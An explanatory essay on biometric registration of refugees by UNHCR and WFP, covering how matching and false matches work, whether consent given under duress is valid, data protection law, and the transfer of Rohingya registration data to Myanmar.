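# Biometric data taken from aid recipients without a free choice, and how AI systems should treat it

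## What aid agencies collect and how biometric matching works

Biometric registration means recording a person's fingerprints, irises or face so that a computer can recognise them later. Humanitarian agencies began using it in the early 2000s and now hold such records on tens of millions of refugees and other people who live on aid. Many of those people could not have refused without risking their food, shelter or papers. At least one government has since obtained some of the records, which included people who had fled it, and copies could end up in the data that developers use to train, test or run AI systems. It is hard to judge whether an AI system should handle a record with that history without knowing what the record contains and what a computer can do with it.

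### At the registration desk

Suppose a woman has just crossed a border and is registering with UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency. According to UNHCR's staff guidance, *Implementing registration within an identity management framework*, the interviewer should explain what registration is for. The interviewer should also tell her that taking part is voluntary, that she must answer truthfully, and that UNHCR may pass basic details about her to the host government. The interviewer should then ask about her name, family, origins and any special needs.

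Staff photograph everyone, including children. Where they can, they also collect fingerprints, iris images or both, which usually takes about 90 seconds. If attempts still fail after five minutes, they should stop and record the failure. Inoue, writing for UNHCR, describes a full set as up to ten fingerprints, two irises and a photograph of the face. A recipient may decline on "legitimate grounds" specific to their own situation, and staff may then still register them and look for another way to deliver aid. If the host government runs the registration, its policy may apply instead.

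UNHCR's *Planning and Preparing Registration and Identity Management Systems* describes the two linked systems that store her details. proGres holds the case file, which includes biography, family links, needs, documents and assistance. The Biometric Identity Management System (BIMS) holds fingerprints and iris scans in a central database that UNHCR sites around the world can check in real time. She leaves with a registration number and a document, perhaps a ration card. When she comes back for food, staff can scan her finger or eye and check it against the records in BIMS before handing over the ration. A household can also name someone else to collect its food.

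In parts of the Middle East, refugees may not need a card, because UNHCR uses a system from the company IrisGuard that stores two iris scans and a face photograph. Biometric Update's *IrisGuard's iris biometrics to support Syrian refugees' return under UNHCR agreement* reports that refugees have used it to draw aid at cash machines, post offices and supermarkets without a phone, PIN or document. This is a real convenience for someone who lost everything on the journey, but it also makes their access to food depend on an iris scan.

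BIMS held fingerprints and iris scans of 15.7 million people at the end of 2023, up from 8.8 million in 2019, according to Loiselle's *UNHCR and Biometrics*. Biometric Update's *UNHCR looks to face biometrics as QR code standard advances* reports that by mid-2026 UNHCR was using BIMS, IrisGuard or both in more than 95 countries. New enrolment has slowed, mainly for lack of money. UNHCR's *Access to territory, registration and documentation* (2026) reports that the agency supported 1.9 million individual registrations in 2025, down from 2.7 million the year before. Funding shortfalls had cut its capacity to register people by almost half.

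The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, works on a larger scale. According to its *Annual Performance Report for 2025*, it reached 120.9 million people in 80 countries that year. Its cloud-based platform, SCOPE, registers households, removes duplicates, draws up beneficiary lists and tracks what people receive, according to WFP's *Introduction* to the system. A SCOPE record can include name, gender, age and household data, and fingerprints "where appropriate", according to a WFP briefing. WFP can also issue a smartcard that stores the holder's fingerprints. WFP says cardholders prove their identity in selected shops at a device that reads the card.

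It is less clear how many people have biometrics in SCOPE. The magazine Geographical reported that the system held almost 63.8 million profiles at the end of 2020. That number is old, and it may include people who never gave a fingerprint, because WFP treats biometrics as an optional part of SCOPE.

### From image to match

Matching starts when a scanner takes an image and software checks whether it is good enough to use. Biometric Update reports that UNHCR's fingerprint software keeps trying for 30 seconds, gradually lowering the quality it requires to the minimum the agency will accept. A poor image at enrolment makes every later comparison harder.

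The software then computes a biometric template: a string of numbers that it will compare in place of the image. For a fingerprint, the numbers typically describe where ridges end or fork and in which direction they run. Two scans of the same finger never give quite the same numbers, because pressure, angle and dirt all differ. So the computer cannot simply test for equality, as it would with a password. It calculates how similar two templates are and declares a match when the score passes a threshold that the operator has chosen. (Researchers have also designed protected templates, which a computer can compare without exposing them.)

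Verification compares a person with one stored record to confirm that she is who she claims to be, as the shop device does when it checks a finger against a card. Identification searches for her biometric among all the records in a database, with no claimed identity to start from. Agencies use identification for deduplication, which means checking a new registrant against existing ones so that nobody enrols twice. Deduplication needs very little information. *Janus* (EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, 2023), a design developed with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reduces the answer to a single bit that indicates whether the person is already in the database. An ordinary central database can reveal much more, including who she is and where she enrolled.

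Any of these comparisons can produce a false match, where the system treats two people as the same person, or a false non-match, where it fails to recognise someone it has already enrolled. The effect of an error depends on where it happens.

| | Verification, when collecting aid | Deduplication, when enrolling |
|---|---|---|
| False match | Someone else can collect the recipient's ration | A newcomer looks like a cheat and may get no registration |
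| False non-match | The rightful recipient may go home without food | A second enrolment slips through, at the agency's expense |

A stricter threshold gives fewer false matches but more false non-matches. Innovatrics, a face recognition company, tested one of its own algorithms at a setting that allowed one false match per million comparisons. Biometric Update reports that the algorithm then failed to match 0.28 percent of pairs showing the same person in a set of visa photographs, and 1.66 percent in a set of identity card photographs. At a rate of 1.66 percent, an aid distribution for 10,000 people would fail to recognise about 166 of them on the first scan. This figure is only an illustration, because camp conditions could well be harder than document photographs.

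For deduplication the false match is the error to fear, and it grows with the database. Call the false match rate for one comparison *f* and the number of records *N*. A newcomer who has never enrolled escapes a false match in one comparison with probability 1 − *f*, and in *N* independent comparisons with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

$$1 - (1 - f)^N$$

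If *f* is one in a million and *N* is one million, an honest newcomer has about a 63 percent chance of being falsely matched with at least one stranger. The chance is only 1 percent with 10,000 records and 9.5 percent with 100,000. With 15.7 million records, the size of BIMS in 2023, a false match is almost certain, and the newcomer would have about 16 of them on average.

Small databases can also produce false matches, because each new person is compared with everyone already enrolled. Enrolling 10,000 people one after another takes roughly 50 million comparisons. At one false match per million comparisons, that makes about 50 false matches over the life of the programme. A typical ICRC programme has between 1,000 and 10,000 recipients, according to EdalatNejad and colleagues.

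The risk of false matches is a good reason to collect prints from many fingers and scans of both eyes. Together, they can push *f*, the chance of a false match in a single comparison, far below one in a million. Keeping the chance of a false match under 1 percent in a search of 15.7 million records requires a rate of about one in 1.6 billion. Shortcuts that use less evidence make false matches more likely. UNHCR's *Emergency registration* guidance allows staff to take irises alone when time is short and add fingerprints later. The agency is also considering face images for deduplication, which would mean relying on a single face instead of ten fingers and two eyes.

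No setting removes both errors, so much depends on the people who handle the alerts. UNHCR tells its staff that a biometric result should not, on its own, exclude anyone from protection or assistance. In Ethiopia, an internal audit by WFP (2025) counted 33,391 duplicate biometric records, which staff were working through. Only 943 of these had appeared in transactions where people collected aid. The count does not distinguish people who enrolled twice from people whom the software confused with someone else, so it is not a reliable measure of fraud.

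Even a correct match can do harm. Kenya took over refugee registration from UNHCR in 2016 and merged the agency's data into its national register of persons. Loiselle writes that an estimated 40,000 of the people UNHCR had registered were Kenyan citizens. Some had enrolled as children, and when they turned eighteen, the state refused them identity cards because their fingerprints were in the refugee database. The state had matched their fingerprints correctly but wrongly treated a refugee record as proof that someone was foreign.

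### Why agencies want it

The most obvious reason for collecting biometrics is that budgets are limited and some people claim aid twice. UNHCR first used iris scans in 2002, on Afghans returning from Pakistan, to stop repeat claims for return assistance. Older methods have weaknesses. EdalatNejad and colleagues found in their work with the ICRC that people fleeing a war often lose their identity papers, and that some governments never issued them any. Community leaders can vouch for who is in need but cannot remember over long periods who has already signed up. A paper list is unsafe because anyone who seizes it learns every recipient's name.

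Donors also influence agencies' use of biometrics. Loiselle notes that voluntary contributions make up 85 percent of UNHCR's budget, and the agency has acknowledged that iris scanning was "important in securing the support and confidence of donors". States that resettle refugees wanted firmer identification after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Under a 2019 agreement, UNHCR sends the US Department of Homeland Security the biometrics of people it refers for resettlement in the United States, including some who will never enter the country.

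In Ethiopia, such pressure changed the system within two years. Before 2023, WFP distributed food there using government lists, and people proved their identity with a name, signature or thumbprint on paper. In June 2023, after allegations that food was not reaching the intended recipients, WFP halted relief and refugee assistance across the country. It then rebuilt the operation around digital records, and by May 2025 it had enrolled 671,000 people biometrically. WFP's *Review of SCOPE In-Kind Rollout* (2025) lists 17 more countries where the agency was introducing the food-tracking module it first built for Ethiopia.

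It is harder to say how much the fingerprints themselves contributed. WFP's investigators found no evidence of a large-scale scheme by its employees or partners to divert food before distribution. They did find recipients selling part of their rations, which WFP's auditors traced mainly to other unmet needs, such as soap, clean water, milling and transport. Biometric checks do not address those needs. At the time of the audit, recipients were still scanning QR codes to collect food, because WFP was still buying the devices for a biometric check.

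*A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues, 2025) uses iris scanning in refugee camps as an example and suggests that a simple code might work well enough at less risk. This seems right for verification, but a code is not enough for deduplication, because a person who wants to enrol twice can leave the first code at home. The case for biometrics is therefore much stronger at enrolment than when recipients pay for goods.

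### When a record leaks

People can't replace their fingerprints as they would a leaked password, which is why *Module 5*, guidance from the UN's migration agency, IOM, treats biometric data as especially sensitive. A thief who obtains a readable template may be able to search for the same person in other databases, or in some cases impersonate her, long after the aid programme has closed. EdalatNejad and colleagues therefore want protection that lasts at least 20 to 30 years. They add that biometric databases can reveal information about health or ethnicity, and in some conflicts people fled because of their ethnicity.

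Non-refoulement, a central rule of refugee law set out in the 1951 Refugee Convention, forbids states to return refugees to a place where their life or freedom is threatened. If the government that refugees fled obtains their registration records, it can learn who left and where they went, which can undermine that protection even if no one is sent back. UNHCR undertakes never to share personal data with the country of origin without the person's consent. Loiselle also notes that the duty generally arises once a refugee reaches a state's territory or border, so a state that can screen people biometrically from far away can keep them from getting close enough to invoke it.

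Before processing starts, agencies can look for such dangers through a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people whose data they will use. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires one where processing is likely to put people at high risk. For a camp registry, a useful assessment would estimate the number of false matches, name the staff who will resolve them, and specify what the agency will do when a host government asks for a copy of the registry.

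If the assessment is poor, or nobody acts on it, recipients have few courts to turn to. Article 105 of the UN Charter and a 1946 convention on the organisation's privileges and immunities shield UN agencies from national courts, and under the prevailing interpretation that immunity is absolute. Loiselle contrasts this with citizens' court challenges to biometric identity schemes in India, Mauritius, Kenya and Jamaica. Courts in the first three countries upheld the schemes but limited them, and Jamaica's Supreme Court struck the scheme down. A refugee has no comparable way to challenge UNHCR. She can complain to its Inspector General's Office, but that office investigates individual staff, and its cases end in discipline rather than a remedy for her. A 2022 UNHCR policy provides for a data protection review committee, which could help if it proves independent.

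Legal privilege can also be protective, letting a humanitarian organisation resist a subpoena for its records, as EdalatNejad and colleagues note of the ICRC. But it doesn't protect a copy that has already left the organisation. What happens to that copy depends on its holder, which may be a company or laboratory that builds AI systems. Refusing such data means declining to take them in, train on them, match against them or analyse them. Quarantining them means keeping them but blocking training, matching and sharing until an authorised body decides what to do with them. Flagging them means attaching a warning that stays with the data, so that later users know the conditions under which they were collected.

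## When agreeing to be enrolled is not a free choice

UNHCR and government staff in Ethiopia told researchers in 2019 that they had never seen a refugee refuse to give fingerprints. According to *Understanding the Lived Effects of Digital ID* (Baker and Rahman, 2020), if someone had refused, staff would have sent them to a "litigation desk", told them more about how UNHCR uses biometric data, and warned them that they could lose their aid if they kept refusing.

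Aid recipients may have enrolled willingly, or because they could not go without the aid. Anyone who later holds their records needs to know which, because consent is the usual justification for taking a person's fingerprints. If the consent was not valid, the holder needs another justification, which may not exist.

### What valid consent requires

Medical ethics, data protection law and aid policy largely agree that consent is valid only if a person understands what she is agreeing to, agrees voluntarily, and can refuse or change her mind later without losing anything she needs. UNHCR also told its staff, in a 2020 guide quoted by Human Rights Watch, that consent requires a genuine choice and the freedom to refuse or withdraw without adverse consequences.

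If an agency offers a ration in exchange for a fingerprint, the recipient can't understand the offer without knowing roughly how long the agency will keep her fingerprint template, who else may receive it, and what could happen if the wrong people did. Even willing staff would struggle to explain this. Loiselle cites what Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum call the transparency paradox, in which an explanation simple enough to follow cannot accurately describe where the data will go. Still, patients consent to drugs without learning pharmacology. A fair standard would require the agency to explain the risks that might change her mind, such as her home government obtaining the record.

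A woman who understands every risk still has to eat, so a better explanation would not make her agreement voluntary. Wang, Lueks and colleagues, who designed an aid distribution system with the ICRC, note in *Not Yet Another Digital ID* (2023) that recipients rarely have any choice over the system they must use. Unless people have another way to register, the result is what *Digital identity, biometrics and inclusion in humanitarian responses to refugee crises* (Holloway, Al Masri and Abu Yahia, 2021) calls "informed coercion".

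Withdrawing consent is even harder. To withdraw freely, a recipient would have to be able to return next month, ask the agency to delete her biometric template, and still collect food. If the agency has already given a copy to a government, deleting its own copy leaves the government's in place.

All this assumes that the ration depends on giving a fingerprint. UNHCR's guidance lets people decline biometrics on legitimate grounds, but what staff tell a recipient at the desk matters more to her than the written guidance.

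### What recipients understood

Baker and Rahman's study for the non-profit The Engine Room covered five countries, with research in refugee camps in two of them. In Ethiopia, the local researcher spoke to 25 refugees in the Histas and Jewi camps in March and April 2019. Twenty-four said nobody had told them how their data would be used. Sixteen had already completed biometric registration, and 15 of those said nobody had asked for their consent. The researcher also watched staff tell people to look into the iris scanner and give their fingerprints without explaining why. Refugees reported explicit warnings that their aid would stop if they did not give fingerprints, and one said, "As a refugee, we do not have much say."

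In Bangladesh, a team held ten interviews, mostly with Rohingya community leaders, and ten focus groups in the camps around Cox's Bazar. UNHCR or government staff had explained the new identity card to the leaders, who passed the information on. Women tended to hear last, through husbands and sons. Baker and Rahman conclude that the leaders had in effect consented on behalf of everyone else. Some refugees said staff had told them that the iris scanner was checking for eye disease, and anyone who believed this had not agreed to biometric registration. The study's case study places this belief in Bangladesh, but its overview places it in Ethiopia.

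The Rohingya did once refuse together, striking for three days in November 2018, largely because the card did not name their ethnicity. The strike ended after officials explained what the card was for and said that the database recorded ethnicity even though the card did not. As a group, the refugees got information that they had not been able to get individually. But people interviewed the following spring still said the card was compulsory for anyone who wanted rations.

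Later work on the same registration drive supports this. *The ejajot of Rohingya refugees in the age of digital humanitarianism* (Hossain, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff did not obtain *ejajot*, or informed consent, from many of the refugees. UNHCR denies wrongdoing, including over a box on the registration form that allowed it to share data with Myanmar.

The emergency in Bangladesh might excuse some of this, since hundreds of thousands of people arrived within months and careful explanation takes time. In Jordan, by contrast, the refugee population was fairly settled and had used iris scans for years. Between February and April 2021, Holloway and colleagues interviewed 45 refugees who lived outside the camps there, 40 of them Syrian. All had given iris scans, and none recalled being told more than that the scan was standard procedure. When one asked what it was for, staff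 said they had no information. Most guessed that it made sure the money reached the right person.

UNHCR's official policy in Jordan allowed refugees to register without biometrics, but none of the 45 refugees knew this, so the policy gave them no real choice. Several said they would hand over whatever they had to for the monthly allowance, and others feared that refusing would make them look suspicious. Some would not complain about faulty scanners in case UNHCR cut off their aid.

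Both samples are small, and neither team tried to make them representative. The Engine Room sought out people likely to have had trouble with identity systems. The Jordanian study recruited volunteers through a Facebook group for people who received aid by iris scan, so it could easily have missed anyone who had refused the scan and gone without aid. The interviews therefore cannot show what share of the people in UNHCR's database gave valid consent.

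But sampling is unlikely to explain such uniform answers. If one refugee in ten in Jordan had known about the alternative, a random sample of 45 would have missed all of them less than 1 percent of the time. The UN's internal auditors also examined biometric registration in five countries in 2016 and found that in four of them UNHCR was giving refugees less information than its own policy required.

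Most of the refugees interviewed in Ethiopia were happy about the opportunities that an identity card might bring, such as a bank account or a driving licence. Some Rohingya were pleased to have the first identity document of their lives. The lack of a free choice therefore doesn't mean that most refugees resented being enrolled, and many might have agreed even if they had been free to refuse.

Recent research has moved towards other kinds of digital identity. Caribou's *Digital Identity and Migration* (2026) comes from a project that ran from November 2023 to September 2025 and included fieldwork in Kenya and Germany. Its case studies are the European Union's digital wallet, a proposed British identity card and a Red Cross identity project. Most of the evidence on what happens at the registration desk therefore still comes from the interviews from 2019 and 2021. Those interviews predate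 UNHCR's current data protection policy, so they cannot show whether practice has improved since.

### Offer or threat

Having no good alternative is not obviously the same as being coerced. Most people work because they need the money, but few would say their employers coerce them. Philosophers have argued for decades about what distinguishes coercion from a lack of good alternatives.

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) starts from the difference between threats, which can coerce people, and offers, which normally do not. His test compares a proposal with a baseline, which is what would have happened in the normal and expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than the baseline. It is an offer if accepting it would leave her better off than the baseline and refusing it would leave her no worse off.

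Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline, meaning what the person could otherwise expect. Nozick noted that "expected" can mean either what is likely to happen or what morally ought to happen. He imagined a slave whose owner beats him every day and now proposes to skip a beating if the slave does him a favour. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating him at all. When the two baselines differ, Nozick suggested using the one that the person receiving the proposal would prefer, which makes the owner's proposal a threat.

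Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) relies on the moral baseline alone. It holds that a proposal coerces someone if it would leave her worse off than she has a right to be and she has no reasonable alternative to accepting it. Wertheimer later compared two doctors who ask equally ill patients for the same fair fee. One is in private practice, and the other works for a public health service that must treat patients free. Only the public doctor is making a threat, because only she owes her patient the treatment.

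The same reasoning applies to enrolment.

| What the recipient could expect without the demand for a fingerprint | What refusing does to her | What the proposal is |
|---|---|---|
| No aid, because aid is charity that nobody owes her | Leaves her where she was | An offer |
| Aid, because somebody owes it to her | Deprives her of food she has a right to | A threat |
| Aid, because she is already receiving it | Takes away food she was counting on | A threat on Nozick's test, even if aid is charity |

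Something like the last row happened in Ethiopia. When biometric registration began there, some refugees, particularly those from Yemen, did not register. A UNHCR employee told the Engine Room's researcher that the agency had cut their aid until they registered, and that enrolment then rose.

Whether aid is owed is harder to settle. UNHCR depends mostly on voluntary contributions, and no particular donor has a duty to feed a particular camp. However, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises a right to adequate food, and the 1951 Refugee Convention requires states to give refugees lawfully staying in their territory the same public relief as citizens. These treaties bind states rather than aid agencies, and Bangladesh never joined the Refugee Convention.

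A better argument rests on humanitarian organisations' own promise to give aid according to need alone. Once a donor has paid for a family's food, an agency that withholds it for any other reason breaks that promise. Enrolment therefore looks more like the public doctor's demand than the private doctor's fee.

The agency can plausibly reply that it owes people aid subject to reasonable checks, since a ration claimed twice may leave someone else without one. If so, demanding a fingerprint is a threat only where it goes beyond what fair distribution requires. That depends on whether a less intrusive check would have worked.

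Joseph Raz and Joel Feinberg focused more on the person's options. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz imagined a woman alone on a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. She makes choices all day and nobody threatens her, but every choice is about staying alive. Raz denied that she is autonomous, because autonomy requires an adequate range of acceptable options. Carol Gould argues that free consent may require a basic level of material support as well as the absence of constraint, and Loiselle applies this point to refugees.

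Feinberg went further in *Harm to Self* (1986) and argued that some offers are themselves coercive. His example is a millionaire who will pay for an operation to save a poor woman's child if she becomes his mistress. The millionaire did not cause the illness, and he gives her an option she did not have before. Feinberg still held that the millionaire coerces her, because he uses her desperation to get something she would otherwise refuse. An aid agency has far better motives, since it wants fingerprints mainly to share out food, but it too attaches a condition to something the recipient cannot turn down.

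These philosophers disagree mostly about when to blame the person making the proposal. Someone who has inherited a database of fingerprints needs a term that describes the recipient's situation without assigning blame. "Duress" can mean a situation in which a person would lose something she cannot do without if she refused, whether or not anyone intends a threat. Coerced data are then records gathered from people under duress. An agency can hold coerced data even if all its staff were kind and its proposal was an offer by Nozick's test.

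### Agreeing in desperate need

A serious objection to treating consent under duress as invalid is that people can validly consent even when they have no acceptable alternative. Suppose a patient with gangrene agrees to an amputation because he will otherwise die. As Wertheimer pointed out, his consent is valid, and the surgeon may operate. If desperate need made consent invalid, doctors could not rely on the agreement of the people who most need treatment. Telling refugees that nothing they agree to counts would also be insulting.

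A patient who needs an amputation to survive can still validly consent to it, so need alone does not invalidate consent. The example is a weaker defence of fingerprinting aid recipients, because the amputation itself saves the patient, while taking a fingerprint does not feed anyone. A closer comparison would be a surgeon who refused to operate unless the patient let the hospital keep his fingerprints. The patient's consent to the operation would be valid, but his consent to the fingerprinting would be doubtful.

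An agency might argue that it needs fingerprints to help people properly, just as a surgeon needs a blood test before an operation. That would be a good argument if true, but how true it is will vary from place to place. In Ethiopia, a UNHCR informant told the Engine Room's researcher that the agency had found fewer than 500 double registrations among more than 500,000 refugees, or less than 0.1 percent. Biometrics may also have deterred some people from trying to register twice, so the true benefit could be larger, but the figure does not suggest that food distribution would have collapsed without them.

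Consent to an operation also covers only that operation, so the hospital may not sell the patient's tissue afterwards. Similarly, a recipient who validly agreed to a fingerprint check for food did not agree to let a government search her record or a company train a face recognition model on her photograph. Whether Nozick or Feinberg was right hardly matters for uses like these, because nobody asked her to agree to them.

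### What the rules require

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent in Article 4(11) as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. Under Recital 42, which helps interpret the articles, consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse or withdraw without detriment. Under Recital 43, consent should not serve as the legal ground for processing personal data where a clear imbalance between the parties makes free consent unlikely, particularly if one of them is a public authority.

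Under Article 7(4), anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether a provider made its service conditional on consent to data processing that the service did not need. Recital 43 goes further and presumes that such consent is not free. The same presumption applies where people cannot consent separately to different uses, as when a single signature covers both food distribution and sharing data with a government.

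Requiring a fingerprint in exchange for a ration does badly on every test of free consent. The imbalance of power is clear, and going hungry for refusing is certainly a detriment. If the agency does not need the fingerprint to distribute food, Article 7(4) also weighs against treating the consent as free. If it does need the fingerprint, it should rely on another legal ground, since the recipient cannot really decline. The GDPR does not govern most registration desks, because they are outside Europe and UN agencies have legal immunity, but it does cover many European charities and companies, including some that might later receive the records.

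Marelli's *Handbook on data protection in humanitarian action* (2024), the aid sector's main guide, reaches much the same conclusion. The handbook, which the ICRC's legal and data protection staff have long worked on, advises organisations not to rely on consent when people have no real choice because they need the aid and cannot get it elsewhere. The same advice applies when an operation is too large for everyone to be asked properly, or when the technology is too complex for people to weigh the risks. If an organisation could not give aid without the person's agreement, that agreement cannot be its legal basis.

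The handbook also warns against taking a fingerprint as proof of consent from people who cannot write, as some aid workers have done. This can mean collecting biometric data in order to record permission to collect data.

UNHCR now follows its *General Policy on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* (2022), which is due for review by the end of 2027. Its 2015 policy on refugees' data remains in force but is subordinate to the 2022 policy. The 2022 policy defines consent much as the GDPR does, but consent is only one of six grounds on which UNHCR may process personal data. An enrolment can therefore comply with the policy even if the refugee's consent was invalid, as long as another ground applies.

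### Doing without consent

A lawful basis is a ground on which data protection rules allow an organisation to process personal data. Besides consent, three matter most for aid. An organisation can rely on vital interests when it needs the data to protect someone's life, health or safety, for instance to get food to people after an earthquake. It can rely on public interest when the work is part of its mandate under national or international law, such as UNHCR's mandate to protect refugees. And it can rely on its own legitimate interests, such as preventing fraud, unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh them.

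Vital interests easily justify keeping a list of hungry families. The case for taking their fingerprints is less clear, because the main purpose is to prevent double claims. The ICRC handbook allows processing on public interest or legitimate interest grounds only if it is truly necessary, not just convenient. UNHCR's rules are broader. They allow processing that is necessary for its mandate "or otherwise enables" it, although a separate principle limits the data to what each purpose requires. The GDPR is stricter about biometric data used to identify people. Under Article 9, an organisation can invoke vital interests only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and most adults registering for aid are capable.

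There is a good case for dropping the language of consent. Doing so is more honest than collecting signatures from people who cannot refuse, and it makes the agency, which knows far more about the risks, responsible for judging them. Holloway and colleagues cite Linda Raftree's argument that consent often shifts liability onto the people least able to understand what could go wrong.

A person whose consent is required can refuse without giving a reason. If the agency relies on another basis, she has at most a right to object. Under UNHCR's policy, she must have "legitimate grounds" relating to her own situation, and the agency can reject her objection for several reasons, including its "overriding operational needs and priorities". If she complains and is dissatisfied with the response, she can ask a committee to review the case. The High Commissioner appoints the committee's members, at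 least one of them from outside UNHCR, and makes the final decision on its recommendation. She may obtain deletion of her data or a written apology, but not financial compensation.

This is why some people in the sector are uneasy about the change. One aid professional told Holloway and colleagues that their organisation avoided relying on legitimate interest where it could, because doing so might look like "an easy way out of proper accountability". Loiselle complains that talk of consent sounds hollow if an agency can bypass consent whenever it is inconvenient to obtain.

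Another option is to ask communities as well as individuals. Loiselle discusses Gould's proposal for collective consent, under which the people affected would take part in decisions about new technology. The Rohingya strike suggests that refugees can bargain effectively as a group. But when staff in the same camps relied on community leaders to pass on information, women heard about the card last, so a collective decision could easily leave out those with the least say.

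The objection is strongest against agencies that drop consent and put nothing in its place. An agency can accept that consent is not its legal basis and still let people decline biometrics without losing aid, as the ICRC has committed to do. It would have to pay for a second way of registering, and some people might use that route to claim twice. But it could count the people who declined and still received food, which would be evidence of how free its recipients were to refuse. UNHCR's operation in Ethiopia had no such evidence in 2019, when its staff had not yet seen anyone refuse.

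## Rohingya refugees: registration data passed to Myanmar

UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered Rohingya refugees in 2018. UNHCR says that staff asked every family whether Bangladesh could share their details with Myanmar, and that those who said no received the same aid as everyone else. But almost all the refugees whom the advocacy group Human Rights Watch later interviewed said they had thought the registration was only for aid and a headcount.

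The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, whose government denies them citizenship. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began an operation that drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh, where they joined hundreds of thousands who had fled earlier violence. By early 2021 Bangladesh had given Myanmar the names of at least 830,000 refugees, along with photographs and thumbprints.

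### How the records reached Myanmar

Plans to send the refugees back came before the joint registration. In November 2017 Bangladesh and Myanmar signed a repatriation agreement under which Bangladesh would vet refugees before Myanmar made its own checks. A further agreement on procedure allowed the governments to use data from UN agencies "as and when necessary", and included a verification form for extensive personal details. Bangladesh had taken refugees' biometrics in 2017, but according to an evaluation UNHCR published in December 2018, this first registration had not recorded enough about their families and places of origin for the lists Myanmar wanted.

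UNHCR signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh in January 2018. Their joint registration of refugees began that June, with staff collecting fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and details of each family, its place of origin and its relatives overseas. UNHCR shared much of this data with the Bangladeshi government. It told Human Rights Watch that it could not release the agreement without Bangladesh's permission, so outsiders cannot check what limits the agreement set.

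Refugees over 12 received a Smart Card linked to their biometrics. They needed the card for food, health care and other services. UNHCR persuaded the government to print on the card a commitment that nobody should force the holder to return to Myanmar.

Bangladesh sent its lists to Myanmar in six batches between 2018 and 2020, according to BSS's *Myanmar starts confirming Rohingyas' eligibility for return with first list of 180,000* (2025). UNHCR said it had no part in drawing up the lists, but acknowledged that those from 2019 onwards used names and other data from the joint registration, in "analog" form, such as non-digital images of thumbprints.

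That format is probably a weak safeguard, because anyone with a clear image of a thumbprint can scan it and compute a template. Processing hundreds of thousands of prints this way would take more work than copying a digital database, and the poorer prints would be unusable, but a government could do it.

By early 2021 Myanmar had cleared about 42,000 people for return. When UNHCR asked them, nearly all were unwilling to go. Bangladesh tried to begin returns in November 2018 and again in August 2019, but nobody went back either time.

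### What refugees told Human Rights Watch

Between September 2020 and March 2021, Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 Rohingya refugees about their registration. It also spoke to 20 aid workers, analysts, activists, journalists and lawyers who had observed the registration or taken part in it. It sent questions and findings to UNHCR in February and April 2021 and received a response on May 10.

Of the 24 refugees, 23 said they had believed registration was only for getting the Smart Card, receiving services and being counted. They said they gave their details aloud to an officer, who typed them into a computer. They did not remember signing anything. At the end, the officer handed them a printed receipt in English, which only three of the 24 could read.

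The receipt included a box marked "yes" or "no" to show whether Myanmar's government could receive the information. One of the three refugees who could read English read his receipt on the walk home and found that the officer had marked "yes" without asking him. He was angry, but he had already given his data and he needed the services. Anyone who later obtains such a database therefore can't assume that a "yes" in the consent field means the refugee agreed.

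Only one of the 24 said an officer had asked for his consent to share data with Myanmar. He agreed, but told Human Rights Watch, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card". He had also assumed that UNHCR would allow sharing only once it was safe to return.

Twenty-one of the refugees later learned that their names were on lists of people whom Myanmar had cleared for return. All 21 left their shelters and hid in other camps, fearing that Bangladesh would send them back. Twelve were added to the lists in 2019, when Bangladesh was using data from the joint registration. The other nine may have been on earlier lists that relied on the government's own data, so their cases are weaker evidence of UNHCR's role.

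The sample was small and far from random. Of the 24 refugees, 21 were on the cleared lists, although Myanmar had cleared only about 5 percent of the names it received. These refugees had gone into hiding because of what happened to their data, and that could well have affected how they remembered an interview from two years earlier. The findings therefore cannot show what share of refugees knew about the transfers or would have refused.

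These accounts are still good evidence against UNHCR's claim that staff asked everyone. One accurate account of an officer ticking the box without asking would show that the procedure sometimes failed, and 23 similar accounts make it unlikely that only one careless officer was responsible. UNHCR says it confirmed consent family by family, so a relative may have answered for some of the people interviewed. This might explain some of the accounts, but probably not that of the man who gave his own data and then found the box ticked.

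A different group of refugees also provides some support. In 2019, before Human Rights Watch began its interviews, they told The Engine Room's researchers that officials had assured them nobody would share their details with Myanmar. They were already worried that this might be untrue.

### UNHCR's reply

UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. It said in its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) that staff had asked refugees two separate questions. One was whether partners in Bangladesh could have their data to provide assistance. The other was whether Bangladesh could share the data with Myanmar to establish where the refugees had lived and their right to return.

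According to the statement, staff counselled people individually in their own languages, explained that refusing would not affect their aid, and confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking a signature. UNHCR had run an information campaign beforehand, and it said that families who refused to share data with Myanmar still registered and received the same services.

Several of the refugees' accounts partly fit this. The man who found the ticked box remembered a senior UNHCR official telling a community meeting that the agency and Bangladesh would share information with Myanmar "in the future, if you agree". Another remembered staff promising to share nothing until he gave permission, and said they never came back to ask. Both men had evidently heard that their data might be shared, but they seem to have expected a separate request later. UNHCR conceded that more thorough counselling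 might have helped some refugees understand.

UNHCR's records could settle part of the dispute. If officers took signatures after confirming consent twice, the agency should have the forms, and an independent reviewer could compare them with the accounts of the people who supposedly signed. UNHCR could also publish the number of families who refused. It told Human Rights Watch that the vast majority had agreed but gave no figure.

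UNHCR's strongest argument concerns the right to return. Most Rohingya have no official papers proving they come from Myanmar, because the state has denied them citizenship for decades. A refugee who cannot prove where she lived may never be able to go home, even if it becomes safe. The agency said the vast majority of refugees in 2017 and 2018 wanted to return if conditions allowed, and refugees told Human Rights Watch the same at the time. This is a good reason to record where people came from, but it does not explain why Myanmar needed the data in 2018, when UNHCR itself thought it was unsafe to return.

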